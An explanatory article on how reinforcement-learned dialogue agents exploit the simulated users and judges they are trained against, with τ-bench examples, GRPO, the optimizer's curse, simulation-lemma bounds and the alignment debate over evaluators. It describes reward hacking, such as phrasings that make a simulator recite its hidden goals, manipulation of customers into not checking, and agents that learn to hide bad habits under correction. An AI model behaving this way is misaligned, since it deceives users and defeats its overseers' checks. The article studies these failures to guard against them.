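# How dialogue agents exploit the simulated people they are trained against

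## How a dialogue agent is trained against a simulated partner

A dialogue agent is a computer program that holds conversations with people, usually to complete a task such as rebooking a flight, explaining a theorem or agreeing on a price. Most current agents run on large language models, which are programs that learn from a great deal of human writing to continue a text plausibly. To teach an agent skills that this fluency doesn't provide, such as choosing which question to ask a vague customer or when to refuse one, developers often use reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for how well things went, and becomes more likely to take the actions that led to higher rewards.

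Trial and error takes more conversations than developers can practically hold with people, so a second program takes the person's place. This program is called a partner model, or a user simulator when it imitates a user seeking help. The practice is older than today's language models. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) reviewed about a decade of work on spoken dialogue systems that learned by talking to artificial users. A persistent difficulty is that the agent earns its reward from an imperfect imitation of a person.

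### A flight change, from request to update

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of customer-service tasks that many later training experiments use, either directly or in its successor, τ²-bench. Its airline half has 50 tasks and an invented database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets a written airline policy and software tools for looking up and changing bookings. A language model plays the customer.

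Before a conversation starts, the simulator receives an instruction describing who the customer is, what they want, what they would accept instead and perhaps their temperament. For example, the customer might have bought a basic economy ticket that morning and want to fly a day later, but be willing to cancel and book a new ticket. The agent never sees this instruction, so it has to work from the policy, the tools and the customer's opening message.

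The agent asks for the customer's ID and reservation number and looks up the booking. The airline does not allow changes to basic economy flights, but the booking software does not enforce this rule, so the agent could make the change anyway. A good agent explains the restriction and mentions that customers may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking. The simulator takes the conversation so far and generates the customer's reply, for example agreeing to cancel and rebook. The agent lists the details, waits for a yes, cancels the old reservation and books the new flight. The simulator then outputs a stop marker, which ends the conversation.

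A script then computes the reward by comparing the airline's database with the single correct end state that the task's author wrote down in advance. In τ-bench, the reward is 1 if the two match and the agent told the customer all the facts the task requires, and 0 otherwise.

One such number says little, so the usual procedure repeats the task. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, trained models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 165 τ-bench tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the customer, and ran each task eight times over. They then compared the eight results using group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the recent experiments in this field. If r_i is the reward of conversation i, its advantage is

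A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If two of the eight flight-change conversations succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the agent's messages somewhat more probable in the successful conversations and somewhat less probable in the failed ones. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to that round's update.

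Older methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how promising a situation is. GRPO instead compares each answer's score with the average for its group. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this removes the need for a critic, which would typically be as large as the model itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO needs more samples because the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with others in its group. The full objective also limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities, and it usually includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference copy of itself, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

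*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this scheme gives every turn of a conversation the same advantage, so a turn that asks for a missing date gets the same credit as one that repeats a failed search. The calculation also doesn't distinguish a skilful message from one that succeeded only because it happened to suit the simulator.

The method works, at least when the agent is tested with another simulator. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the airline tasks with DeepSeek-V3 as the customer, using a variant of GRPO that also rewards individual turns. On a separate set of airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the customer, the model's success rate rose from 58.0% to 69.5%.

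### The partner as environment

In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever responds to the learner's actions. A chess program's environment is the board and the opponent, and a dialogue agent's is mostly the other speaker. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes most systems this way, with the user as the environment and the system as the agent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups a simulated user's reply with predicted webpages and terminal output. In each case, a model predicts what comes next from the current state and a proposed action.

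Some notation makes this exact. Let *h* be the history, meaning everything in the conversation so far, including the results of tool calls. The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing the next message *a*, and π(a | h) is the probability that it sends *a* after *h*. The partner answers with a reply *u*. For real people the reply follows some distribution p_real(u | h, a): the probability that a person at this point, having just read *a*, would answer *u*. The simulator supplies a substitute, p_sim(u | h, a). Both also depend on what the person wants, which the symbols take as given. Tool results aside, the probability of a whole training conversation is then a product of alternating terms:

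π(a_1 | h_1) · p_sim(u_1 | h_1, a_1) · π(a_2 | h_2) · p_sim(u_2 | h_2, a_2) · …

Training changes only the π terms. In the Meta set-up described in *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) freeze their simulator before agent training begins. Zhao and colleagues likewise leave the customer's messages out of the quantity they optimise, so the agent learns only from its own words. Deployment keeps the trained π and replaces p_sim with p_real.

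The simulator therefore controls which replies the agent practices with, as well as the tone of the conversation. If p_sim assigns almost no probability to an angry reply, or to a customer misremembering the reservation number, the agent gets almost no practice handling that reply or what would follow it.

### What plays the partner, and why

The oldest partner models run on hand-written rules. Kwan and colleagues describe agenda-based simulators, which draw a random goal, keep a stack of what the user still has to say or find out, and work through the stack by fixed rules. Writing the rules takes expertise, and each new domain needs a new set.

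A second approach estimates the simulated partner's replies from recorded conversations. Schatzmann and colleagues describe first training a statistical model on a corpus to predict how users tend to reply in a given context, then training the dialogue system against that model for as long as its developers like.

Language models took over the roles of both agent and simulated user. A role-playing simulator is a general-purpose model prompted to act as a user, as in τ-bench. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes this as the most common choice. It takes almost no work to set up, but because the model was trained to be a helpful assistant, it tends to be clearer and more obliging than most people. A fine-tuned simulator is trained further on real conversations to predict the user's next message. The one in the same paper was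 trained on WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Phan and colleagues add a stage in which the simulator also learns from people's own reports of why they sent a message and how they took the reply.

Schatzmann and colleagues explained that recorded conversations cover too few situations for an agent to learn from them directly. Dialogue corpora at the time held on the order of a thousand annotated conversations, while one system they cite had around 10^87 possible dialogue states. Recordings also contain only the customer's replies to messages the system actually sent, and an agent trying a different message needs to know how the customer would have replied to it.

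An agent could be trained in live conversations with real users, but *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) calls this expensive in many domains, and later experiments support that. Zhao and colleagues needed roughly 33,000 conversations for each model, with 165 tasks, eight conversations per task and 25 passes through the data. In 2024, Yao and colleagues paid about 23 cents per retail task for a customer simulated by GPT-4. At that rate, 33,000 simulated customers would cost about $7,600. Recruiting people for that many conversations would be a much larger undertaking. GRPO also needs eight attempts from the same starting point, and a person who has already had the conversation can't return to that point.

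### Two places for error

Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, distinguish designing the environment, which means getting the simulated user's replies right, from getting the reward right. People tend to treat these as one problem. But the program that plays the user need not be the one that scores the result, and either the replies or the reward can be wrong while the other is right.

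Their example of a problem with the simulated partner's replies is a doctor in training. Real patients leave things out, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because nobody has asked in a way that jogs their memory. A simulated patient gives its age, symptoms and history almost unprompted. Even if the reward perfectly measured whether the doctor reached the right diagnosis, the training would still leave out most of the skill of taking a history.

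The ways a reward can be wrong depend on how it is computed. A check of the final database state, as in τ-bench, is easy to run and hard to dispute, but it covers only the outcome. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can violate the policy by acting without the customer's explicit consent and still score 1. Zhao and colleagues also dropped the requirement to tell the customer certain facts, because in their runs it interfered with learning to use the tools. An agent trained on that reward is not penalized if it changes a flight correctly but leaves out the price the customer asked for.

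Many conversations leave no database to check, so developers often use a judge, a language model that reads the conversation and scores it. A policy can learn to exploit the judge's preferences. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models that were supposed to write like human speakers learned to raise their scores from a small judge with overlong replies, needless reassurance and word-for-word repetition of recent turns. Adding a length term to the reward led to other exploits. A much stronger model not used in training was less susceptible to the same replies, which suggests that much of the problem was specific to the small judge.

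The remaining common source of reward is the simulated person's own rating, where the model that played the customer also reports how satisfied the customer is. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares this kind of reward with an external judge in training a small assistant. Using the simulated person's rating avoids running a separate judge, and there is some reason to trust it, since the person served is often the best authority on the service. But the same model then supplies both the customer's replies and the reward, so a mistake it makes about people can affect both.

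### Exploits, overfitting and manipulation

An agent can score well in training and still serve people badly for different reasons. Considering what would happen if a person replaced the simulator helps distinguish these reasons.

An exploit is behaviour that earns reward because the partner model responds differently from a person, so it stops working when the agent talks to real people. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which uses the term "user-simulator hacking", gives the example of phrasings that draw extra hints out of the simulator. In the flight case, an agent might find a wording that makes the simulated customer recite its hidden instruction, including the fallback options. The agent would then finish the task without having asked a sensible question. The same wording would fail with a real traveller, who has no instruction to recite.

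An agent that overfits to its simulator learns habits that work only for a narrow range of customers. Bao and colleagues observe that simulated users are almost always cooperative and fully informative. Suppose every simulated traveller gives the reservation number and the new date in the opening message. The agent learns to act on complete requests but never learns to ask for missing details, so it serves vague customers badly. It has not benefited from an error in the simulator, because a real customer who was equally clear would get equally good service. One possible symptom of overfitting is that an agent performs better with the simulator it was trained with than with another. In an exploratory comparison, Bao and colleagues trained agents with two simulators of different sizes. After four passes through the data, the agents did better with their own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points,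 but after eight passes the order had reversed, so the symptom is not dependable.

Manipulation learned against a simulated partner keeps working on real people because it exploits a weakness they also have, one the simulator may copy accurately. An accidental example in τ-bench shows how this could start. A simulated customer wanted to exchange a desk lamp for a less bright one, but approved a lamp of the same medium brightness without checking. Yao and colleagues note that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that the agent has to handle this. The database check scored the conversation 0, so the agent got no reward for it. If the reward had been the customer's approval, the same conversation would have earned full marks, and an agent could have learned to present any available lamp in a way that discourages checking. Testing that agent with a different simulator would reveal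 the habit only if the new simulated customer were more careful than people usually are.

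## Why maximising reward searches for the simulator's errors

Training reinforces whatever earns reward from the simulator. Some behaviour earns it because real people would respond well too, and some because the simulator mispredicts how they would respond. The algorithm receives only the reward, so it reinforces both alike.

Let J_real(π) be the average reward a policy π would earn with real people, and J_sim(π) the average it earns with the simulator. The difference is the simulator's error for that policy, e(π):

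J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π).

The developer wants a high J_real but can only measure the sum of J_real and the simulator's error, and a policy can have a high sum because the error is high.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same problem in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They showed that we should expect the recommended option to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average.

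The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in a few lines. Let π̂ be the policy that scores best with the simulator and π* the one that would do best with people. Since π̂ won,

J_real(π̂) + e(π̂) ≥ J_real(π*) + e(π*).

With people, π* does at least as well as π̂, so e(π̂) is at least as large as e(π*). Now suppose the simulator is unbiased, meaning that its error for any policy named in advance averages zero. Then e(π*) averages zero, so e(π̂) averages at least zero. The average is usually positive, because a policy that the simulator underrates seldom scores highest in the simulator.

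In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed. With three options, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten, the average is 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce this overestimate. If the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction (the original paper printed 0.22). Early in an agent's training, such differences probably reduce the overestimate, since some variants of the agent forget to ask for the reservation number and others don't. Later, when the remaining variants serve people about equally well, errors have more influence on which one scores highest.

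Smith and Winkler also point out that errors shared between options do less harm. If a simulator inflates every policy's success rate by the same amount, the policies' ranking doesn't change. Training can favour the wrong policy only when the errors differ between policies.

Suppose the candidate policies' real success rates are normally distributed with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Suppose also that the simulator's errors across policies are normally distributed with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, and are independent of the real success rates. The simulated success rates then have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.071.

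The highest of 100 independent normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring candidate of 100 has a simulated success rate of about 0.68. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the candidate's lead over the mean. Its real success rate is therefore about 0.59, which the simulator overestimates by about 0.09. Among 10,000 candidates, the highest draw lies on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the simulated rate is about 0.77, the real rate about 0.64 and the overestimate about 0.14.

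In this example, a harder search raises the overestimate and the real success rate by the same amount. The agent keeps improving, but less than it would with a perfect simulator, where the search would have found a policy with a real rate of about 0.69. How much of the winner's excess comes from simulator error and how much from a higher real success rate depends on their variances. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.10, they would account for four-fifths of the excess.

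Reinforcement learning shifts a single policy towards whatever scored well, rather than picking one from 10,000 finished policies, but there is evidence that the two processes behave alike. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) compared picking the best of many sampled answers with an idealised form of reinforcement learning. Real gains followed the same law under both methods. Aouad and colleagues liken reward optimisation to choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons.

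### When a harder search stops helping

The reassuring result above depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values become rare very quickly. Among draws at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach five. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online essay, explains that this is why a very high total usually combines fairly high quality with a fairly high error, since an extreme value of either is much less likely. If errors have heavier tails, meaning that very large ones are less rare, a very high total most likely comes from a policy of ordinary quality with a huge error.

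*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which grew out of the essay, proves both cases. In the paper's setup, V is the true value of an option, X is the error, and t is the score an option has to reach. The average true value of the options that pass is then E[V | V + X ≥ t]. If X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, this average eventually falls back to the average for all options as t rises, so selection no longer improves true value. If X is independent of V and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average keeps rising with t.

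Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so errors in them can't strictly have heavy tails, but a rare, large error does the same damage. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has found an exploit that always works on the simulator, while the candidate's success rate with real people is no better than average. The other candidates are as before.

| Candidates | Winner's simulated success, no exploit | Winner's real success, no exploit | Winner's simulated success, exploit possible | Winner's real success, exploit possible |
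|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A search through 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of including the exploit, so on average the exploit reduces real performance only slightly. A search through 10,000 almost certainly includes the exploit and selects it, which gives a policy with a perfect simulated score that is no better than one picked at random.

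*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports a similar pattern in an experiment with people. An assistant earned more and more reward in conversations with a role-playing simulator, but in a study with 283 participants it then won only 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant. This doesn't prove the assistant had found an exploit, because one that had merely overfitted to predictable users might do equally badly.

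Both of Kwa and colleagues' results about selection assume that error and quality are independent, and they concede that this assumption seems to fail in practice. Readers of the essay also questioned it. One argued that a proxy typically works in the ordinary situations it was chosen for and diverges from the goal elsewhere, so its error is nothing like independent noise.

Another counterexample on the same page is more surprising because its errors are smaller. True value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Options within one standard deviation of the average have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest have none. Every error is light-tailed, and the estimates are right on average at each true value. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from middling options with large errors, so selecting hard for score can't raise the true value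 beyond about one standard deviation above average. A simulator might well have errors like these if it imitates customers faithfully in smooth, competent conversations and badly in muddled ones.

### How far simulated and real reward can differ

So far e(π) has been an arbitrary number. In a conversation it comes from particular replies, and this puts a limit on its size.

The limit uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If the distance between real and simulated replies at some point in a conversation is 0.05, the simulator's probability for any kind of reply, such as agreeing or asking about the price, is within five percentage points of the real one. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* describes role-playing simulators as nearly deterministic,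 which by itself can create a large distance. If 70% of real customers accept an offer and the simulated customer always accepts, the distance at that turn is at least 0.30.

Take a conversation with five customer replies and a single reward between 0 and R at the end. Imagine a series of mixed conversations in which a real person answers the first k turns and the simulator answers the rest. At k = 0 the simulator gives every reply, and at k = 5 the person does. Going from one value of k to the next changes who answers a single turn. Everything before that turn is the same, and the simulator handles everything after it. The expected reward can therefore change by at most R times the total variation distance at that turn. Adding up the steps gives

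|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ R · Σ_t E[ TV( p_real(· | h_t, a_t), p_sim(· | h_t, a_t) ) ],

where the expectation E runs over the histories and messages that occur when policy π talks to real people. (Replacing the turns in the opposite order gives the same bound with histories from simulated conversations.) Five turns with an expected distance of 0.05 each allow a gap of 0.25R. For an agent with a simulated success rate of 80%, this means that the real rate could be as low as 55%.

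Results of this type are called the simulation lemma. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) showed that adding up the errors from each turn overstates how they compound, by a wide margin in long conversations, because a conversation can go wrong for the first time only once. If the distance is at most 0.05 in every situation, each turn preserves at least 95% of the overlap between the real and simulated conversations. After five turns, the gap is at most (1 − 0.95⁵)R, or about 0.23R. After 20 turns, addition gives a bound of R, the largest gap possible, while the tighter calculation gives about 0.64R.

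Lobel and Parr also built an example that reaches their limit exactly, which can be restated as a conversation. Suppose an agent's questions are so tedious that 5% of real customers hang up at each turn. The simulated customer never hangs up, and the task always succeeds if the customer stays on the line. The success rate is then 100% in simulation, but with real customers it is 77% after five questions and 36% after 20.

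Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, proved a version for multi-turn dialogue in which the gap grows with the square of the number of turns. Their theorem covers agents that receive a reward at every turn, so a wrong reply early in the dialogue can spoil all the rewards that follow. The total available reward also grows with the number of turns, so the gap grows only linearly as a share of that total. In their experiments, the agent received a single reward at the end, so the linear bound above applies.

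A distance of 0.05 is optimistic. *AutoSim* (2026) compared a prompted language model with real users of a conversational search system. The model wrote 37.5 words per message and the users 12.8. A classifier separated the two with an AUC of 0.88, meaning that it scored the simulated message higher in 88% of pairs of one simulated and one real message. This implies a total variation distance of at least 0.51 between the two collections of messages. At that distance, the bound for five turns is more than 2.5R, which is useless because the gap can never exceed R.

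But much of that distance may not matter. A customer who writes three times as many words may still want the same flight and accept the same alternatives. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) illustrates this with a room in which a television shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the room badly, yet it gives every policy the right value if the static has no effect on the reward. In a partner model, the errors that matter are those that change the conversation's outcome. These can be rare in a simulator that sounds nothing like a person and still occur in one that sounds exactly like a person but always gives in one turn too early.

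### Steering into unfamiliar conversations

The expectation in the bound is over conversations that the trained policy produces, but developers usually test a simulator on other conversations. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), for example, compares real users with simulated ones that talk to a fixed assistant. A good result applies to the kinds of conversation history that this assistant produces. An agent in training keeps changing what it writes, which changes the histories that occur.

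Dann and colleagues warn that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step that a policy learns to revisit. In the flight example, suppose the simulator matches real customers perfectly except after one request, "please list everything relevant to your booking". Real customers answer this vaguely, but the simulated customer recites its whole hidden instruction. If the request comes up in 1% of recorded turns, the average distance on the recordings is at most 0.01, which looks excellent. But an agent that makes the request in every conversation gets a badly wrong reply each time.

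Dann and colleagues measure this with a coverage constant κ, the largest factor by which any policy under consideration visits a situation more often than the data do. Their guarantee multiplies the average error on the data by κ. Here the average error is 0.01 and κ is at least 100, so the guarantee allows an error of 1, the largest possible. If the recordings never contain the situation, no finite κ exists and the guarantee doesn't apply. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a related form of the simulation lemma, with one term for the model's error on its data and another for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. Training the policy increases the second term even if the simulator doesn't change.

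The agent can find such a request without knowing anything about the simulator, because it only has to write it once by chance. Suppose a message that triggers the recital appears in one conversation in 10,000. In a run of 33,000 conversations, roughly what Zhao and colleagues needed for each model, it would appear about three times. If the task is hard, the other seven attempts in the group of eight probably fail. Under GRPO, a lone success in the group has an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1.73 each when two succeed. The algorithm therefore most strongly reinforces rare successes on tasks where the agent otherwise fails, and it reinforces a lucky exploit in the same way. The update makes the agent slightly more likely to write the message again, and the process repeats.

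Dann and colleagues define a second learning problem in which the agent's reward is the simulator's error at each step. Under some smoothness assumptions, the highest score achievable in this problem limits the gap between simulated and real reward for every policy. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms could therefore be used to train an agent to look for a simulator's weak points. Ordinary training maximises a sum that includes e(π), so it also favours errors that raise the reward.

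Longer conversations make this worse, both because the sum has more terms and because the agent has more chances to steer the simulated customer. Once the customer has said something no person would say, every later reply continues a history that doesn't occur in real conversations. The distance may therefore be much larger at turn ten than at turn one, and an average over a whole corpus hides the difference. Researchers who train agents inside learned models of physical systems often keep simulated runs short for this reason, a defence discussed in a later section.

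The bound is a ceiling on the gap, and three things don't follow from it. It doesn't follow that the gap is anywhere near the ceiling, since the simulator's errors may have no effect on the reward or may cancel out. Nor does it follow that the gap favours the simulator. A simulated customer who is more suspicious than real ones makes a policy look worse than it is, and the agent may then give up something that people would have liked. It also doesn't follow that training will find an exploit that exists. If the agent would write the necessary message once in a billion conversations, 33,000 attempts will almost certainly miss it. (Whether a partner model could be free of exploits altogether is a separate dispute.)

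The bound doesn't show whether the simulator overestimates or underestimates a policy's reward, but the optimizer's curse implies that training favours overestimated policies among those it reaches. Lobel and Parr show that if the gap is at most some amount for every policy, the policy that is best in simulation falls short of the truly best one by at most twice that amount. With a gap of 0.25R, the loss could still be as much as half the maximum reward.

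### Flawed scores and flawed replies

Most measurements of what happens when optimisation continues for too long come from a related problem, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train a language model to score well with the reward model. Unlike a simulated person, the flawed model here only scores answers and doesn't take part in the conversation.

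Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage at low cost by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a proxy reward model on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised against the proxy while tracking the gold score. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The gold score rose at first, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and later stalled or fell. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model.

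Kwa and colleagues found little sign of the heavy tails that could explain the fall. Two open reward models scored random strings and text from a language model, and most of the score distributions looked close to normal. This makes dependence between error and quality the likelier cause. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the true value inevitably rises and then declines under a broad class of methods like best-of-n. That can't hold for every kind of error, since Kwa and colleagues show that the true value keeps rising when the error is light-tailed and independent of quality.

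Aouad and colleagues have since worked out how the peak depends on the amount of data. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence that the developer allows, σ the standard deviation of true quality among answers, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The real gain is then at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The term with M arises because, in their model, comparisons carry no information about answers that never appear in them. The developer can therefore do no better than find the best answer among those compared. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and may lower the real score.

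They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M fitted the peak gold score almost perfectly (R² = 0.992), but log M itself fitted about as well (0.990). Under either fit, the peak rises slowly with more data. Even with p at its maximum of 1, where the ceiling starts highest, 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only 37%.

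A partner model has the same weakness, because recorded conversations cover only some of the histories an agent can create. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) calls errors in the replies a behavioural gap and errors in the score an evaluative gap. The model scores each conversation once, after it ends, so if every score is off by at most 0.05R, the average reward is also off by at most 0.05R, however long the conversation was. Behavioural errors can add up over several turns. As shown above, errors of 0.05 at each of five turns can shift the average reward by up to 0.25R.

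Flawed simulated replies are also harder to catch than flawed scores. A person can check a score by reading the conversation and scoring it themselves. But a single simulated reply is rarely enough to show an error, because real people at the same point would write many different things. The error is in how often the simulator gives each reply, and measuring that requires many people to respond to the same conversation history.

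An experiment by Wang and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of flawed replies. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to edit documents in conversation with a simulated user. A formula computed the reward by comparing the final document with a target text, so the simulator had no part in the scoring. After training with a prompted simulator, the model scored 26.1, below the untrained model's 32.2. With a simulator fine-tuned on conversations, it scored 34.6. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the prompted simulator accepting bad edits that a real user would have rejected. But the fine-tuning conversations came from a larger language model, so the experiment compares two artificial users. On a mathematics task, training with the prompted simulator raised accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3%, perhaps because solving a problem depends less on the user's replies than editing a document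 to their taste does.

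## Whether a partner model can be made safe to optimise against

A developer who catches an agent exploiting its simulated customers can correct the simulator and train again. Researchers disagree about whether repeated corrections could make a partner model safe to optimise against, or whether the agent would always find another error. Most of the dispute is about evaluators in general, meaning any person or model whose ratings guide an agent, and only part of it applies to simulated people.

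### An agent that decides by consulting an evaluator

Some AI alignment researchers argue that no evaluator is safe for an agent whose only aim is a high rating. Their argument has three premises:

1. The agent picks whichever plan it expects the evaluator to rate highest.
2. The agent can choose from an enormous range of plans, and any evaluator that people know how to build greatly overrates some of them.
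3. The agent is capable enough to find those plans.

The agent will therefore pick a plan because of a mistake in the rating, even if it knows what the evaluator was supposed to measure.

In one thought experiment, a mother wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about what she would rate as working hard and behaving well. Either way, he studies at first. But the boy who cares about ratings chooses his plans by consulting a mental model of his mother. As he gets cleverer, he notices that plans score slightly higher if they put him near the gym teacher, whom she has a crush on, so he works a little less and spends more time in the gym. Eventually he discovers that if he scribbles certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of her returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.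 The boy who cares about hard work has no reason to look for such a plan, because scribbling symbols isn't work.

One proposed solution is to make the evaluator more capable as the agent improves, since judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Critics reply that this advantage disappears when the agent knows how the evaluator works and designs plans to exploit it. They doubt that even a human-level evaluator could withstand a human-level agent that does this.

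Other proposed fixes make the agent search less hard. A satisficing agent accepts any plan that scores above a threshold. But the evaluator may still overrate a plan picked at random from those above a high threshold, and if ratings are capped at 1, bad plans may share the top score with good ones. A quantilising agent picks at random from the best-rated fraction of some ordinary set of plans, such as those a person might suggest. The defenders ask which set and fraction would leave mostly good plans, and whether any would. These questions don't prove that quantilising fails, and a later section covers it as a practical method.

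Critics also object that the thought experiment compares a flawed evaluator with a child whose values are exactly right, even though training is no more likely to produce perfect values than a perfect evaluator. Defenders reply that the values don't have to be perfect, because a boy who likes sweets a bit too much still does his homework, while a boy who wants high ratings looks for his mother's mistakes.

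### What carries over to simulated people

The defenders limit their argument to agents that make decisions by consulting an evaluator. They don't object to using an evaluator's scores in training, provided the agent learns to pursue the task itself.

That limit excludes most dialogue agents. A policy trained with GRPO against a simulated traveller writes the kinds of messages that earned reward in training, without first checking how the simulator would likely react to each one. The simulator therefore only has to be accurate about messages that come up while the agent is learning, rather than every possible message.

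The training algorithm still favours the simulator's errors, as the previous section showed, but its search is weaker than the child's. Trial and error can find only exploits that the agent happens to produce, whereas the child can work out the blackboard trick without having tried it. The search also stops when training stops, so if an exploit then fails on real travellers, the agent won't look for another.

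An agent that plans with its own model of the listener drafts several candidates for each message, predicts the reply to each and sends the one with the best predicted outcome. The candidate that scores best is often one whose outcome the model has overestimated. This is the optimizer's curse, and it applies to every message the agent sends, in deployment as well as in training. The listener's actual reply shows whether the prediction was right, so the agent gets some correction. That helps against messages that exploit errors in the model, because the real reply differs from the predicted one, but it doesn't help against manipulation, where the person responds as predicted.

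A language model that reasons before it writes could fall between these cases. If it recognised that the customer was simulated, it could work out what would make that simulator agree. It would then be consulting an evaluator in the argument's sense, although nobody designed it to.

### Ability and incentive

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, makes a broader argument that does cover training. The researchers observed that most proposals for aligning a powerful AI system use helper models to train or check it. They knew of no machine-learning system that solved a non-trivial problem and had withstood a well-resourced attack. They therefore expected the main system to exploit its helpers, and judged the risk by that system's ability and incentive to do so.

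The incentive is strong when the helper supplies the training signal and weak when the main system's objective hardly depends on the helper's output. Ability depends on computing power and access. An attacker might know only roughly how the helper works, might be able to send it queries, or might have its code and weights. The attacker doesn't have to be intelligent, since an ordinary optimisation algorithm can play the part. The researchers rated five uses of helper models, stressing that the ratings were subjective:

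| Use of the helper model | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward for reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification, in which an imitation-trained model consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
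| Auditing tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Partner models are not in the table, but by these criteria they belong with learned rewards, because the agent's reward depends on the simulated person's replies and the agent can query the simulator tens of thousands of times. A second simulator used only for a cross-simulator test is more like an auditing tool, because the agent gets no reward from it. There is still some optimisation pressure on the second simulator if developers keep adjusting the training until the agent passes, since they are then selecting agents that happen to suit that simulator as well.

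A commenter in an online discussion of the essay accepted that any reward model fails under enough optimisation, but argued that training can work anyway. Developers can collect fresh human judgements while the agent learns and use them to update the reward model. Between updates, the reward model only has to be accurate about the current agent's behaviour, and a KL penalty limits how much that behaviour changes. On this view, a fragile model makes training more expensive because it needs more human data. The commenter expected that expense to fall as models improved.

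A defender of the essay partly agreed, but thought this could take an enormous amount of work, because people might have to correct most exploits one by one if the partner model doesn't generalise from corrections. The commenter expected a temporary mistake to do little more than make the agent less useful, but the defender worried that an agent rewarded for a bad habit might respond to later correction by learning to hide it. One remedy suggested in the exchange is to return the agent to an earlier checkpoint after each human correction and retrain it with the corrected model, so that it doesn't keep what it learned from the error.

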